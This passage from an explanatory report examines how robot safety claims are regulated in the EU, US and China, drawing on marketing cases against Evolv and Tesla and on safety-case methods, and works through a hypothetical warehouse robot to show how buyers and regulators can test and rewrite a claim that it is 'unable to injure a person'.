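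The wording favours the narrow reading. A frozen network gives different outputs for different images, but the rule that maps images to outputs stays the same, so its behaviour does not evolve in any ordinary sense. If every trained network counted, "self-evolving" would add nothing to "using machine learning approaches".

The purpose of the rule favours the broad reading. The recitals (introductory paragraphs explaining the law's aims) of the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) justify outside assessment by citing "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity". A frozen network depends on its training data and is as opaque as one that is still learning. Intertek notes that only a small subset of AI applications keep learning once in use, so on the narrow reading, a rule written for AI safety functions would apply to hardly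 any of them.

One recital exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen network clearly meets the first condition, but it is doubtful whether it meets the second, because nobody programmed the rule by which it recognises a person.

The narrow reading seems more likely to succeed in court, because the operative text uses the term "self-evolving" and a recital cannot override it. That would be a poor result for safety. Freezing a network lets an assessor test exactly what customers will receive, but it does not correct the network's mistakes. The maker could also retrain the network every month and release a new frozen version each time. Its behaviour would then change as often as that of many learning systems, without the network ever counting as "self-evolving".

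An official answer may come from the Commission's guide to the Regulation. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission had released four chapters by November 2026, on subjects such as cybersecurity and vibration, but that the drafting group had not yet fully agreed on the chapter about AI safety functions. The Commission's guide will not be binding, so until a court rules, a buyer should ask the maker which reading it used and why.

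### Moving machinery out of the AI Act

The same phrase helps decide whether the EU's AI Act affects a robot. The Act imposes its main duties on high-risk AI systems. AI in a product is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component or the product itself, and the law must require an outside assessment of the product. The warehouse robot's policy might well meet the first condition, because the Act counts AI as a safety component if its failure would endanger people. It would not meet the second, because the robot does not need assessment by a notified body. If the narrow reading is correct, the frozen person-detecting network does not meet the second condition either.

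Until July 2026, a robot with high-risk AI was due to come under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, stopped most of the AI Act from applying directly to AI in machinery. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that it adopts under powers from Parliament and the Council. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, and must apply by 2 August 2028.

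The change was a compromise. According to techUK's *EU AI Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026), Parliament wanted to move every product in the same part of the AI Act to its own sector's law, and the Council resisted. Talks collapsed over this on 28 April 2026. On 7 May the two sides agreed to move only machinery, leaving medical devices and radio equipment where they were. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a vote of 423 in favour and 57 against, with 174 abstentions.

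The case for the change is that the two laws overlapped. Mahler showed in 2024 that both required human oversight and record-keeping, with small differences. One required makers to keep data on safety-related decisions for a year, and the other required event logs to be kept for at least six months. A maker would have had to comply with both, without any obvious gain in safety. Ahmadi and Haas (2026) write that the new arrangement replaces these overlapping requirements while aiming to keep the same level of health and safety protection.

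In *AI Omnibus deal*, EDRi, a European network of digital-rights groups, opposed the machinery change, arguing that machinery law deals with physical safety and was never meant to cover the other ways AI affects workers, such as by setting their pace, monitoring them, or making decisions they cannot challenge. EDRi also objected that lawmakers had no proper impact assessment and had reopened the AI Act before its main safeguards applied. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standards work, likewise describes the machinery change as a late and contentious addition.

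The move may make little difference to claims about injuries, because the requirements should be similar and people who know machines will enforce them. EDRi's objection is stronger for harms other than injury. Health and safety requirements may be hard to apply to a warehouse robot that sets an exhausting pace for the people beside it, or to a care robot that treats patients differently because of their religion.

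Much depends on the delegated act, which does not exist yet, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* also stresses. From January 2027 until the act applies, which could be more than 18 months, makers will have to follow the Regulation's own rules on self-evolving systems but not the fuller AI requirements. The amendment delayed the equivalent duties for AI in other products to the same date in 2028, so machinery would have faced this gap even if it had not been moved. In the meantime, makers may use standards written for the AI Act. Where none exist, Ahmadi and Haas advise them to assess risks by the current state of technology, partly to protect themselves from liability.

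### Humanoids without a finished standard

The main hazard of a walking humanoid is that it could fall on someone, and no finished standard covers this because ISO 25785-1 is still a draft. The maker can sell the robot in the EU anyway, but it has no presumption of conformity and must show in its own technical file that the risk is acceptable.

Humanoids are in neither part, so the maker does its own assessment, even though there is less agreement about how to assess them than there is for almost any other machine. If they were in Part B, the maker would have to use a notified body, because there is no harmonised standard for them.

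The Commission can change this by adding a category of machines to Part A if they present a serious potential risk and one further condition holds, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risk of a new technology. A 129 kg robot that can fall on people seems a strong candidate. But the Commission has to consider accident data, and there is hardly any for humanoids, since most have worked behind barriers. Its current study of machinery accidents is unlikely to help because it relies on workplace data with few details.

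### Workplace duties and recalls in the United States

No federal agency has to approve an industrial robot before a company sells it in the US. The main legal duty falls on the employer, who must keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. OSHA enforces this duty, along with general rules on guarding machines and locking off their power, but has no regulation specifically for robots. OSHA therefore fined Wanda Holbrook's employer after her death.

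The technical detail is in voluntary standards such as R15.06, the American version of ISO 10218. These still have some legal force, because OSHA can cite a published standard as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard, and a buyer can write one into a contract.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission regulates home robots, but it mostly acts after a product is sold. A company must report promptly if it learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, and the agency can seek a recall. The agency can also impose a mandatory standard, but that process is slow and uncertain, as it was for table saws, where the agency abandoned its proposal.

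The American approach lets new robots reach customers quickly and can address problems nobody foresaw, but regulators usually act only after someone has been hurt or nearly hurt. The European system requires the maker to consider hazards in advance and write down its reasoning. For an ordinary robot, though, nobody outside the company has to read that reasoning before the sale. A claim that a robot is "legal to sell" is therefore weak evidence of safety in either place.

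### China's standards for humanoids

China is building a set of national standards for humanoids. In early 2026 a committee under its industry ministry published a framework that divides the standards into six groups, including computing, limbs, complete robots, applications, and safety and ethics. This gives Chinese makers a single plan, while their European and American competitors must combine standards written for robot arms, trucks and service robots.

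A framework is a plan for writing standards, so no robot can pass it as a test. Chinese national standards with the prefix GB are compulsory, while those marked GB/T are only recommended. A maker that says its humanoid "meets the Chinese national standard" should be able to give the standard's number and prefix and say whether it sets limits on harm or only defines terms.

### Evidence before advertising

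A robot may be legal to sell even if its advertising is illegal. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. Since 1972 it has held that a company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. Later evidence does not excuse a company that lacked this basis, even if the claim proves to be true.

How much evidence is reasonable depends on the kind of claim and product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting the evidence, and what experts in the field consider adequate. If a company advertises a particular level of proof, as in "laboratory tests show", it must have at least that much. Vague praise, such as "the friendliest robot in the world", needs no evidence because nobody would rely on it.

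"Unable to injure a person" is a factual claim, and the maker would need strong evidence for it because someone could end up in hospital if it is false. It is hard to see what evidence would be enough, since neither accident-free hours nor force measurements can establish a claim that broad. The maker could support a narrower claim, such as "presses with no more than 140 N, in tests by an independent laboratory". It would still have to consider the overall impression the claim gives, because a narrow true statement can mislead customers who take it to cover the whole robot.

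### Evolv's weapons scanner

The FTC's case against Evolv Technologies concerned walk-through scanners that use AI to look for weapons. Many of Evolv's customers are schools. The company advertised that the scanners would detect weapons and ignore harmless belongings, so pupils could walk in without emptying their bags. It also claimed that the scanners were more accurate than ordinary metal detectors and had lower labour costs.

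In November 2024 the FTC alleged that these claims were deceptive. According to its complaint, the scanners missed weapons in several schools and stopped pupils for things like laptops and ring binders. In October 2022 a pupil carried a seven-inch knife past a scanner and stabbed another pupil with it. The school then made its scanner more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%.

This exposes the trade-off that the advertising hid. Lowering the threshold of any such detector catches more knives but also more laptops. If a scanner stops half of the people who carry nothing dangerous, a school with 1,000 pupils has to search about 500 of them every morning for no reason. Evolv might have been able to keep each half of its promise at some setting, but customers needed both at the same setting. A robot's person detector has the same trade-off, so its maker should not quote the detection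 rate at one threshold and the robot's productivity at another.

Evolv settled without admitting the allegations. The order bars it from making misleading claims about what its scanners detect, their false alarms, their costs and its test results. Evolv also had to let certain schools cancel their contracts, but it paid no fine. It said the case was about past marketing language, not whether its system worked. The commissioners approved the case unanimously, although Commissioner Andrew Ferguson had reservations about part of it.

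The remedy was mild for a company whose customers had relied on it to keep weapons out of schools. But the case shows that the rule protects organisations as well as individuals, so a warehouse company that buys robots could complain to the FTC. It also shows the limits of enforcement, since the order came two years after the stabbing.

### Tesla's "Autopilot"

A product's name can be a claim too. In 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The systems could steer, brake and change lanes, but a driver had to supervise them constantly. Tesla's website had also described a system designed to make trips with no action from the person in the driver's seat.

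Tesla argued that it told drivers to pay attention and that it had a right to free speech. After a 2025 hearing, an administrative judge found that the marketing broke state law. The judge considered "Full Self-Driving Capability" false and "Autopilot" misleading because it exploited an ambiguity. The warnings did not fix this, since a reasonable buyer could still conclude from the names that the car needed less attention than it did.

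The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted the judge's findings but put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to correct its marketing before any suspension of sales. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name of its more advanced system. It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the DMV announced that it would not suspend the licences.

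Tesla sued the DMV that same month to overturn the finding that it had advertised falsely. It maintains that it repeatedly and clearly tells buyers the cars are not autonomous. It had also complained that no customer had come forward with a problem. That may be a fair point about the size of the penalty, but it is a weak defence of the product names, because someone who trusts a car too much and never crashes has no reason to complain.

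The decision applies only to vehicles in California, but its reasoning is relevant to robots. If a maker calls a product "harmless by design" on the box but lists 12 hazards in the manual, the manual is evidence that the maker knew the claim was wrong.

### Warranty

A categorical claim can also cost the maker money after an accident. Under the commercial code that nearly every US state has adopted, a seller's statement of fact about the goods becomes an express warranty if it is part of the basis of the bargain. The seller need not use the word "warranty" or intend to give one. A general disclaimer of all warranties does not cancel a specific promise that contradicts it.

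The clearest example is the "Golfing Gizmo", a ball on an elastic cord that a company sold in the 1960s for practising golf at home. On the packaging, the company told players to drive the ball with full power and promised, "Completely safe ball will not hit player". A 13-year-old boy's club caught the cord, and the ball struck him on the head and caused brain damage.

In *Hauter v. Zogarts* (1975), California's Supreme Court held the seller liable for misrepresentation, breach of warranty and defective design. The seller said it had not meant the statement to cover this kind of accident. The court replied that what a buyer would reasonably believe mattered, not what the seller intended. The boy did not have to show that the seller had been careless or dishonest.

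If the manufacturer had printed on the box that the ball would not hit a player who struck it cleanly, the misrepresentation claim would have been much weaker. Similarly, a robot maker that describes its robot as "unable to injure a person" is answerable for all accidents. It can limit this to accidents under specific conditions by claiming instead that the robot "will stop before it touches an adult who is walking towards it on a dry floor".

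Marketing can influence a jury even when the user was plainly at fault. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a crash in which a car on Autopilot killed a woman and badly injured her boyfriend. The driver, who had been reaching for his dropped phone, testified that he had trusted the car to brake. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla's publicity had encouraged that trust. The jury made Tesla liable for about $243 million, including punitive damages.

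### The new EU Product Liability Directive

The EU has rewritten its rules on compensation for defective products in Directive 2024/2853. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that makers place on the market or put into service after that date. Germany's law was still in parliament in May 2026, according to Launer and Karrasch. The old rules still apply to earlier products, so two identical robots in the same warehouse could fall under different rules.

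Under both regimes, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the maker was negligent. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts consider how the product was presented when deciding this. A categorical claim therefore raises the standard the robot must meet. If the maker has said that a robot cannot crush a hand, people are entitled to expect that it will not, and a warning in the manual does not make a defective product safe.

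The new directive makes such cases easier to bring against robot makers. It counts software, including AI models, as a product, so the supplier of a learned policy can be liable as well as the company that built the robot. If an injured person presents a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the robot did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. Failing to comply with the Machinery Regulation could therefore decide a compensation case too.

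Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and they cannot claim for damage to property used solely for business. The hypothetical warehouse could not recover the cost of a toppled rack under it, but a worker hurt by the rack could claim for the injury. The warehouse and the maker cannot remove the worker's right by contract.

The maker also remains liable for defects caused after the sale by software updates under its control. If an update makes the warehouse robot drive faster than its stopping distance allows, the maker cannot defend itself by showing that the robot was safe when it was delivered.

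## How a regulator or buyer can check a claim

Most robots need no outside assessment before sale, so anyone who wants to check a claim has to ask for the maker's safety reasoning and look for places where it could fail. The warehouse robot that its fictional maker calls "unable to injure a person" can serve as a complete example.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for its use. It breaks a top claim into sub-claims, and breaks those down again until each one rests on evidence such as a test report. The practice spread after industrial disasters such as the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

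Engineers often draw the argument in goal structuring notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York began developing in the early 1990s. Rectangles hold claims, parallelograms describe how sub-claims support a claim, and circles refer to evidence. Other shapes record context and assumptions. A diagram makes a weak link easier to find, but SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) states that using the notation does not establish that an argument is true.

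*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) works through the example of an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The sub-claims cover low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection, the three hazards in the maker's log. Hawkins then looks for doubts about each step. A hospital might use the pump in ways the user's guide does not describe. The log might also be incomplete, and in the example it omits allergic reactions, which earlier pumps had caused.

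Some objections show that a claim is false, while others show only that the argument for it is inadequate. If the warehouse robot bruises someone's shin, the injury is evidence against the claim. If the testers never loaded the robot with a box, the claim may still be true, but their results don't establish it.

Hawkins lists five ways a maker can answer a doubt. It can show that the doubt is mistaken, change the design or the argument, or add evidence that a document is reliable. It can also rely on the operator to do something, such as regular maintenance, or monitor the product in use for signs of trouble. A buyer should first check whether the maker has used either of the last two, because they usually create work for the buyer.

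### UL 4600 and AMLAS

UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety cases of machines that move without human supervision. It was written mainly for driverless cars, but UL's *Intent and key principles* also mentions mining, agriculture and maintenance. The standard gives long lists of topics for a safety case to cover, but UL says that it sets no pass/fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk. In Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, Philip Koopman, who helped develop it, says, "We're not standardizing the product." A claim that a robot "meets UL 4600" therefore means that its safety case covers the right topics, not that the robot has passed a test.

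Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that UL 4600 leaves it to whoever writes the safety case to define "safe". A buyer should read that definition before the argument. They also stress that someone or something has to keep a machine within its operating conditions. A pilot is supposed to avoid weather the aircraft can't handle, but a machine with no human in charge usually has to enforce such limits itself.

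AMLAS, a method from the University of York, produces a safety case for a machine-learning component. Its six stages cover the component's role, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The method produces 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to emergency braking for pedestrians.

Much of the work is turning a safety requirement into something an engineer can measure. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that has to identify pedestrians near a crossing from 50 metres away. This requirement becomes a limit on how loosely the car's neural network may draw a box around each pedestrian. Another sample requirement is to identify anyone in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. A network that only just met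 this could be wrong 7% of the time, which might be acceptable if an independent scanner also detected people, but not if the network were the only safeguard.

AMLAS takes the safety requirements for the whole system as given, so a flawless AMLAS case can rest on a bad requirement. It also focuses on networks that learn from labelled examples. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapt it to policies that learn by trial and error, using a simulated delivery vehicle as their example. One of their requirements is that the vehicle "will not collide with the obstacle" "with probability of 0.1". Read literally, this allows a collision on 90% of missions. They presumably mean that the probability of a collision must be at most 10%. A buyer who finds such a sentence in a contract should have it rewritten.

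### Paper safety

In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the inquiry, recalls that the aircraft had a history of fuel leaks and had very hot pipes in the bottom of its fuselage. The defence ministry had outsourced the safety case, which produced a lot of paper. Hawkins quotes the inquiry's verdict that the safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish" and missed the key dangers. The inquiry concluded that a careful safety case would have saved the aircraft.

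Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the study of the Therac-25, argued against making safety cases the basis of US regulation in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Writing on a safety engineers' mailing list, Leveson (2014) summarised her main objections:

- People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to overlook evidence that it is not, and reviewers have the same bias.
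- Regulators cannot be experts in every kind of argument a company might present.
- Reviewing the arguments takes too many people. Norway had about 100 specialists for 105 offshore installations, while the US had about 60 inspectors for 3,500.
- Nobody has shown that safety cases work better than fixed rules, which civil aviation uses with very good results.

Wilkinson replies in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that the remedy for bias is rigorous challenge by a competent regulator. Wilkinson helped develop safety-case regulation for offshore oil in Britain and Australia, and says both countries depend on it. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who also support safety cases, concede in *Safety Cases* that the evidence for their value is poor and that the worry about bias is credible, but add that few safety activities have better evidence.

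Leveson's point about staffing seems strongest for robots, because a regulator could face hundreds of designs that change every month. But fixed rules depend on experience, and there is little of it yet with humanoids and learned policies. In the meantime, a safety case is still useful to a reader who treats it as a list of claims to challenge. An easy way to guard against bias is to write down, before reading the safety case, which results would prove the claim false.

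### Rewriting "unable to injure a person"

The buyer should begin with its own site. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) advises companies to settle where a humanoid will work, what it will do, with whom and under what conditions before they talk to a maker. This is equally good advice for a robot on wheels. The warehouse and the maker might then agree on this wording:

| Part | Rewritten claim |
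|---|---|
| Harm | The robot causes no injury that needs more than first aid by hitting or clamping someone, dropping a box, tipping over or handing over something harmful |
| Boundary | The robot, its supplied grippers, the boxes it carries, and one numbered software version |
| Conditions | Working adults who walk at up to 1.6 m/s, aisles closed to the public, a dry and level floor, boxes of up to 5 kg, and a top speed of 1 m/s |
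| Faults | Any single failed part, and any command from the learned policy |
| Evidence | A named document or test for each hazard |

Each condition also needs someone or something to enforce it. The safety controller can cap the speed, and a locked door can keep out the public. A weight sensor in the wrists could stop the robot from lifting heavy boxes, if that sensor is part of a safety function. The warehouse has to keep the floor dry, since nothing on the robot does, or have the maker recalculate the stopping distance for a wet floor.

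### The worst-command test

The worst-command test does not require the assessor to list in advance every movement a learned policy will make, which nobody can do. Instead, the assessor assumes that the policy always issues whichever command would do the most harm, and asks whether the rest of the robot still prevents the injury. If it does, the claim does not depend on training, and a new version of the policy cannot undermine it. If not, the maker needs evidence about how often the policy misbehaves, and can make only a probabilistic claim.

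Existing practice includes parts of this idea. Germany's accident insurers have installers switch off every limit that is not a safety function before they measure contact forces. Under AMLAS, engineers may set less demanding requirements for a learned component if a component without machine learning backs it up.

A safety case can also rely on the policy's good behaviour. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, built a case for SimLingo, a driving model that accepts instructions from its user. Part of their argument is that the model rejects dangerous instructions, whereas the worst-command test is based on the assumption that it won't. They built the case for a simulator and left deliberately hostile instructions to later work.

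The most harmful command may be a gentle one, such as opening a gripper at the wrong moment. The assessor should also consider everything else the policy can change, because a policy that can redraw the scanner's zones can disable the scanner. To run the test physically, an engineer can disconnect the policy, send chosen commands straight to the motors with the safety system switched on, and use a dummy in place of a person.

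### Verdicts for the warehouse robot

The table applies the test to each hazard, using invented evidence. "Supported" means the evidence covers the claim whatever the policy does. "Supported under conditions" means it does so only while someone maintains the listed conditions. "Unsupported" means the maker has not shown the claim to be true, even if the robot rarely causes that injury.

| Hazard | What prevents the injury | After the worst command | Result that would refute the claim | Verdict |
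|---|---|---|---|---|
| The base hits someone | Scanner, safety controller and wheel drives | Still prevented | The moving base touches a dummy that approaches at 1.6 m/s | Supported under conditions |
| An arm hits someone | The policy | Not prevented | An arm swings into a dummy beside the parked robot | Unsupported |
| One gripper clamps a hand | Weak motors | Still prevented | A force sensor reads more than 140 N | Supported |
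| Both arms press a box onto a hand | Weak motors | Not prevented | The same | Unsupported |
| A box falls on someone | The policy | Not prevented | The grippers release a box that the shelf does not hold | Unsupported |
| The robot tips over | The policy, which carries boxes low | Not prevented | A wheel lifts during a hard stop | Unsupported |
| The robot hands over something harmful | The policy | Not prevented | It passes a worker a knife blade first | Unsupported |

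The function that stops the wheels to prevent an impact has a probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH) of 6 × 10⁻⁷, within performance level d, but its certificate leaves out the arms. If the maker adds the 14 arm drives, at 1 × 10⁻⁷ each, the total rises to 2 × 10⁻⁶ and the rating falls to c. A single safety switch that cuts power to both arms would be better. If the switch has a PFH of 1 × 10⁻⁷, the total is 7 × 10⁻⁷ and the rating stays at d. The arms would then need brakes to hold them up, and the installer would have to enlarge the scanner's zone to cover their reach.

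Suppose an outside laboratory tested for clamping by running the arm motors at full power on ten robots. It never measured more than 110 N from one gripper, and the pressures were also within ISO's limits. These results are the maker's best evidence because they do not depend on software. But the laboratory tested one arm at a time. If both arms push a 5 kg box down onto a hand on a shelf, the box's weight adds 49 N and the force could reach 110 + 110 + 49 = 269 N, nearly twice the limit for a trapped hand. Weaker motors would solve this, as long as they could still lift the box.

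The robot can drop a box on someone because its grippers open whenever the policy commands it, even above a person's head. An interlock could keep them closed until the shelf is carrying the box, but it should let them open only when they carry almost none of the weight. Suppose a 49 N box has its centre of mass 5 cm past the edge of the shelf, and the grippers hold it 25 cm past the edge. The grippers then carry 49 × 5/25, or about 10 N, and the shelf carries the other 39 N. An interlock that opened the grippers once the shelf carried three-quarters of the weight would let this box fall.

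The maker tested for tipping by stopping the robot hard with the box held low over the base, because the policy normally carries the box there. The worst command is to drive at full speed with the box held high and far forward. Suppose the robot's 60 kg is centred 0.2 m behind the front wheels and 0.4 m up, and the 5 kg box is 0.7 m in front of the wheels and 1.8 m up. Gravity resists tipping with a moment of 9.8 × (60 × 0.2 − 5 × 0.7) = 83 N·m. Braking at 3.3 m/s² produces a larger forward moment of 3.3 × (60 × 0.4 + 5 × 1.8) = 109 N·m, so the rear wheels lift.

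The stop lasts only 0.3 seconds, so on a level floor the robot would probably rock and settle back. But if a front wheel caught the edge of a pallet, the robot could fall onto the person it was stopping for. The safety controller could prevent this by limiting the robot to a very low speed unless its arms are folded. If tests confirmed that this worked, the verdict would improve to "supported under conditions".

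Suppose the maker reports 300 staged handovers without harm. By the rule of three, up to 1% of handovers could still be harmful. The switch that cuts power to the arms would also help here, because the robot could no longer hand anything to a person inside the scanner's zone. It would have to leave the item on a bench and back away, which would be slower, but nobody would be handed a knife blade-first. A worker could still pick up a leaking bottle from the bench, so someone has to check what goes into the boxes.

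On this evidence, the maker could defend two claims. The first is that, under the listed conditions, the base stops before it touches an adult, and the stopping function fails at a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The second is that a single gripper cannot press on a hand with more than 140 N. The warehouse could still buy the robot and put a fence around it.

### Documents to demand

The risk assessment should list hazards for cleaning, repair and clearing jams as well as for normal work. The buyer can check the list by asking its own staff which accidents they expect and seeing whether each one is there. If any are missing, the buyer has reason to ask how the maker compiled the rest of the list.

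Each certificate should name the organisation that issued it, the exact product and version, the safety function it covers and the edition of the standard.

The buyer should check that the PFH calculation includes every part the function needs. The buyer should also ask what share of failures the maker assumed would have a common cause, and where that figure came from.

The list of assumptions may be the most valuable document. For the warehouse robot, it would include the dry floor, the 1.6 m/s walking speed and regular cleaning of the scanner. The buyer should write the name of a responsible person beside each assumption. If no one can be responsible for an assumption, the claims that depend on it are unsupported at that site.

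Finally, the buyer needs raw incident data instead of a total of accident-free hours. The data should include near misses, falls and every time the scanner stopped the robot, with the date, site, software version and a description of what happened for each. The maker should also state how many of the hours the robots spent within reach of people. A sudden rise in scanner stops after an update suggests that the robots are approaching people more closely under the new policy.

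A maker may have good commercial reasons to keep some of its documents confidential. It can instead let an outside assessor read them under a confidentiality agreement and report the conclusions. If it refuses that too, the buyer should treat the claims that depend on those documents as unsupported.

### Tests on the buyer's own site

The warehouse can learn a lot from a few days of tests with dummies and sensors on its own floor.

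- **Contact force.** A tester measures the force wherever the robot could trap someone, including the space under a box held by both arms.
- **Stopping distance.** The robot drives at top speed with its heaviest load on the most slippery floor it will use. The maker's figures predict that it stops within 0.25 m. If it needs 0.35 m, the separation from people has to grow from 1.84 to 2.26 m, because a person keeps walking during the longer stop.
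- **Blocked sensors.** A tester covers the scanner, smears it with dust and unplugs its cable. The robot should stop each time and stay stopped. The tester should also try a kneeling dummy and one that leans into the aisle from a ladder.
- **Loss of power.** Someone cuts the power while the robot is driving and again while it is holding a box at full height. The brakes and grippers should hold, and the robot should not start moving by itself when the power returns.

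These site tests are good at finding a badly drawn scanner zone or a weak brake, but they cannot confirm a failure rate. Thirty stops without a failure are compatible with failure in up to 9.5% of stops. The buyer still needs the PFH calculation to cover rare failures, and also needs the site tests because the calculation assumes correct installation.

### Contract terms

The buyer should have the rewritten claim, including its conditions, put into the contract. If a maker advertises a robot as harmless but will not sign this much narrower promise, the refusal suggests that it does not trust its own advertising.

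*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) argues that safety must remain a priority throughout a robot's deployment, which in practice means controlling updates. The maker should announce each update in advance, describe what it changes, and let the buyer refuse it or return to the previous version. Policy updates should not be able to change the speed cap, the scanner zones or any other safety setting. If an update changes one of these, the buyer repeats the site tests before people go back into the aisles.

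The buyer should report injuries, near misses and failed stops to the maker, which should pass the reports on to every other customer within a few days. The hospitals that used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had no such arrangement.

The contract should also let the buyer bring in an outside assessor, who can send test commands directly to the motors and see the full incident log. The maker may protect trade secrets, but it should not be able to choose the assessor alone or suppress the findings. Without these terms, a buyer that finds a fault may be unable to warn anyone.

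### Small buyers, large buyers and regulators

A workshop with two of these robots would run them for about 8,000 hours a year in total. At a PFH of 6 × 10⁻⁷, it should expect the wheel-stopping function to fail dangerously about once in 200 years, so it will learn almost nothing about that function from its own experience. It probably has no safety engineer either. It can still ask for the five documents, apply the worst-command test on paper, and spend a day blocking sensors, cutting the power and measuring stopping distances with a tape. For the calculations, it could share the cost of an assessor with other small customers or ask its insurer for help. If the answers are poor, installing a fence will cost less than investigating further.

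A company with 500 robots should expect slightly more than one such failure a year. It can afford to have its own engineers read the whole safety case and an outside laboratory repeat the force measurements. It should start with a few robots behind barriers, then compare scanner stops across sites and software versions before removing any barrier. It also has the bargaining power to get contract terms that a small buyer could not, such as a requirement that the maker offer the same incident reports to all its customers.

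A regulator is responsible for all 1,000 robots and for everyone else's too. Judging by Leveson's staffing figures, it cannot read every safety case closely, so it has to choose what to examine first. Categorical claims in advertising are a good place to start, followed by large fleets near the public and any serious hazard that only a learned policy prevents. Unlike a buyer, a regulator can also require every maker to report incidents in the same form, buy a robot anonymously and test it, and stop sales of a model before the same fault injures people at a second site.
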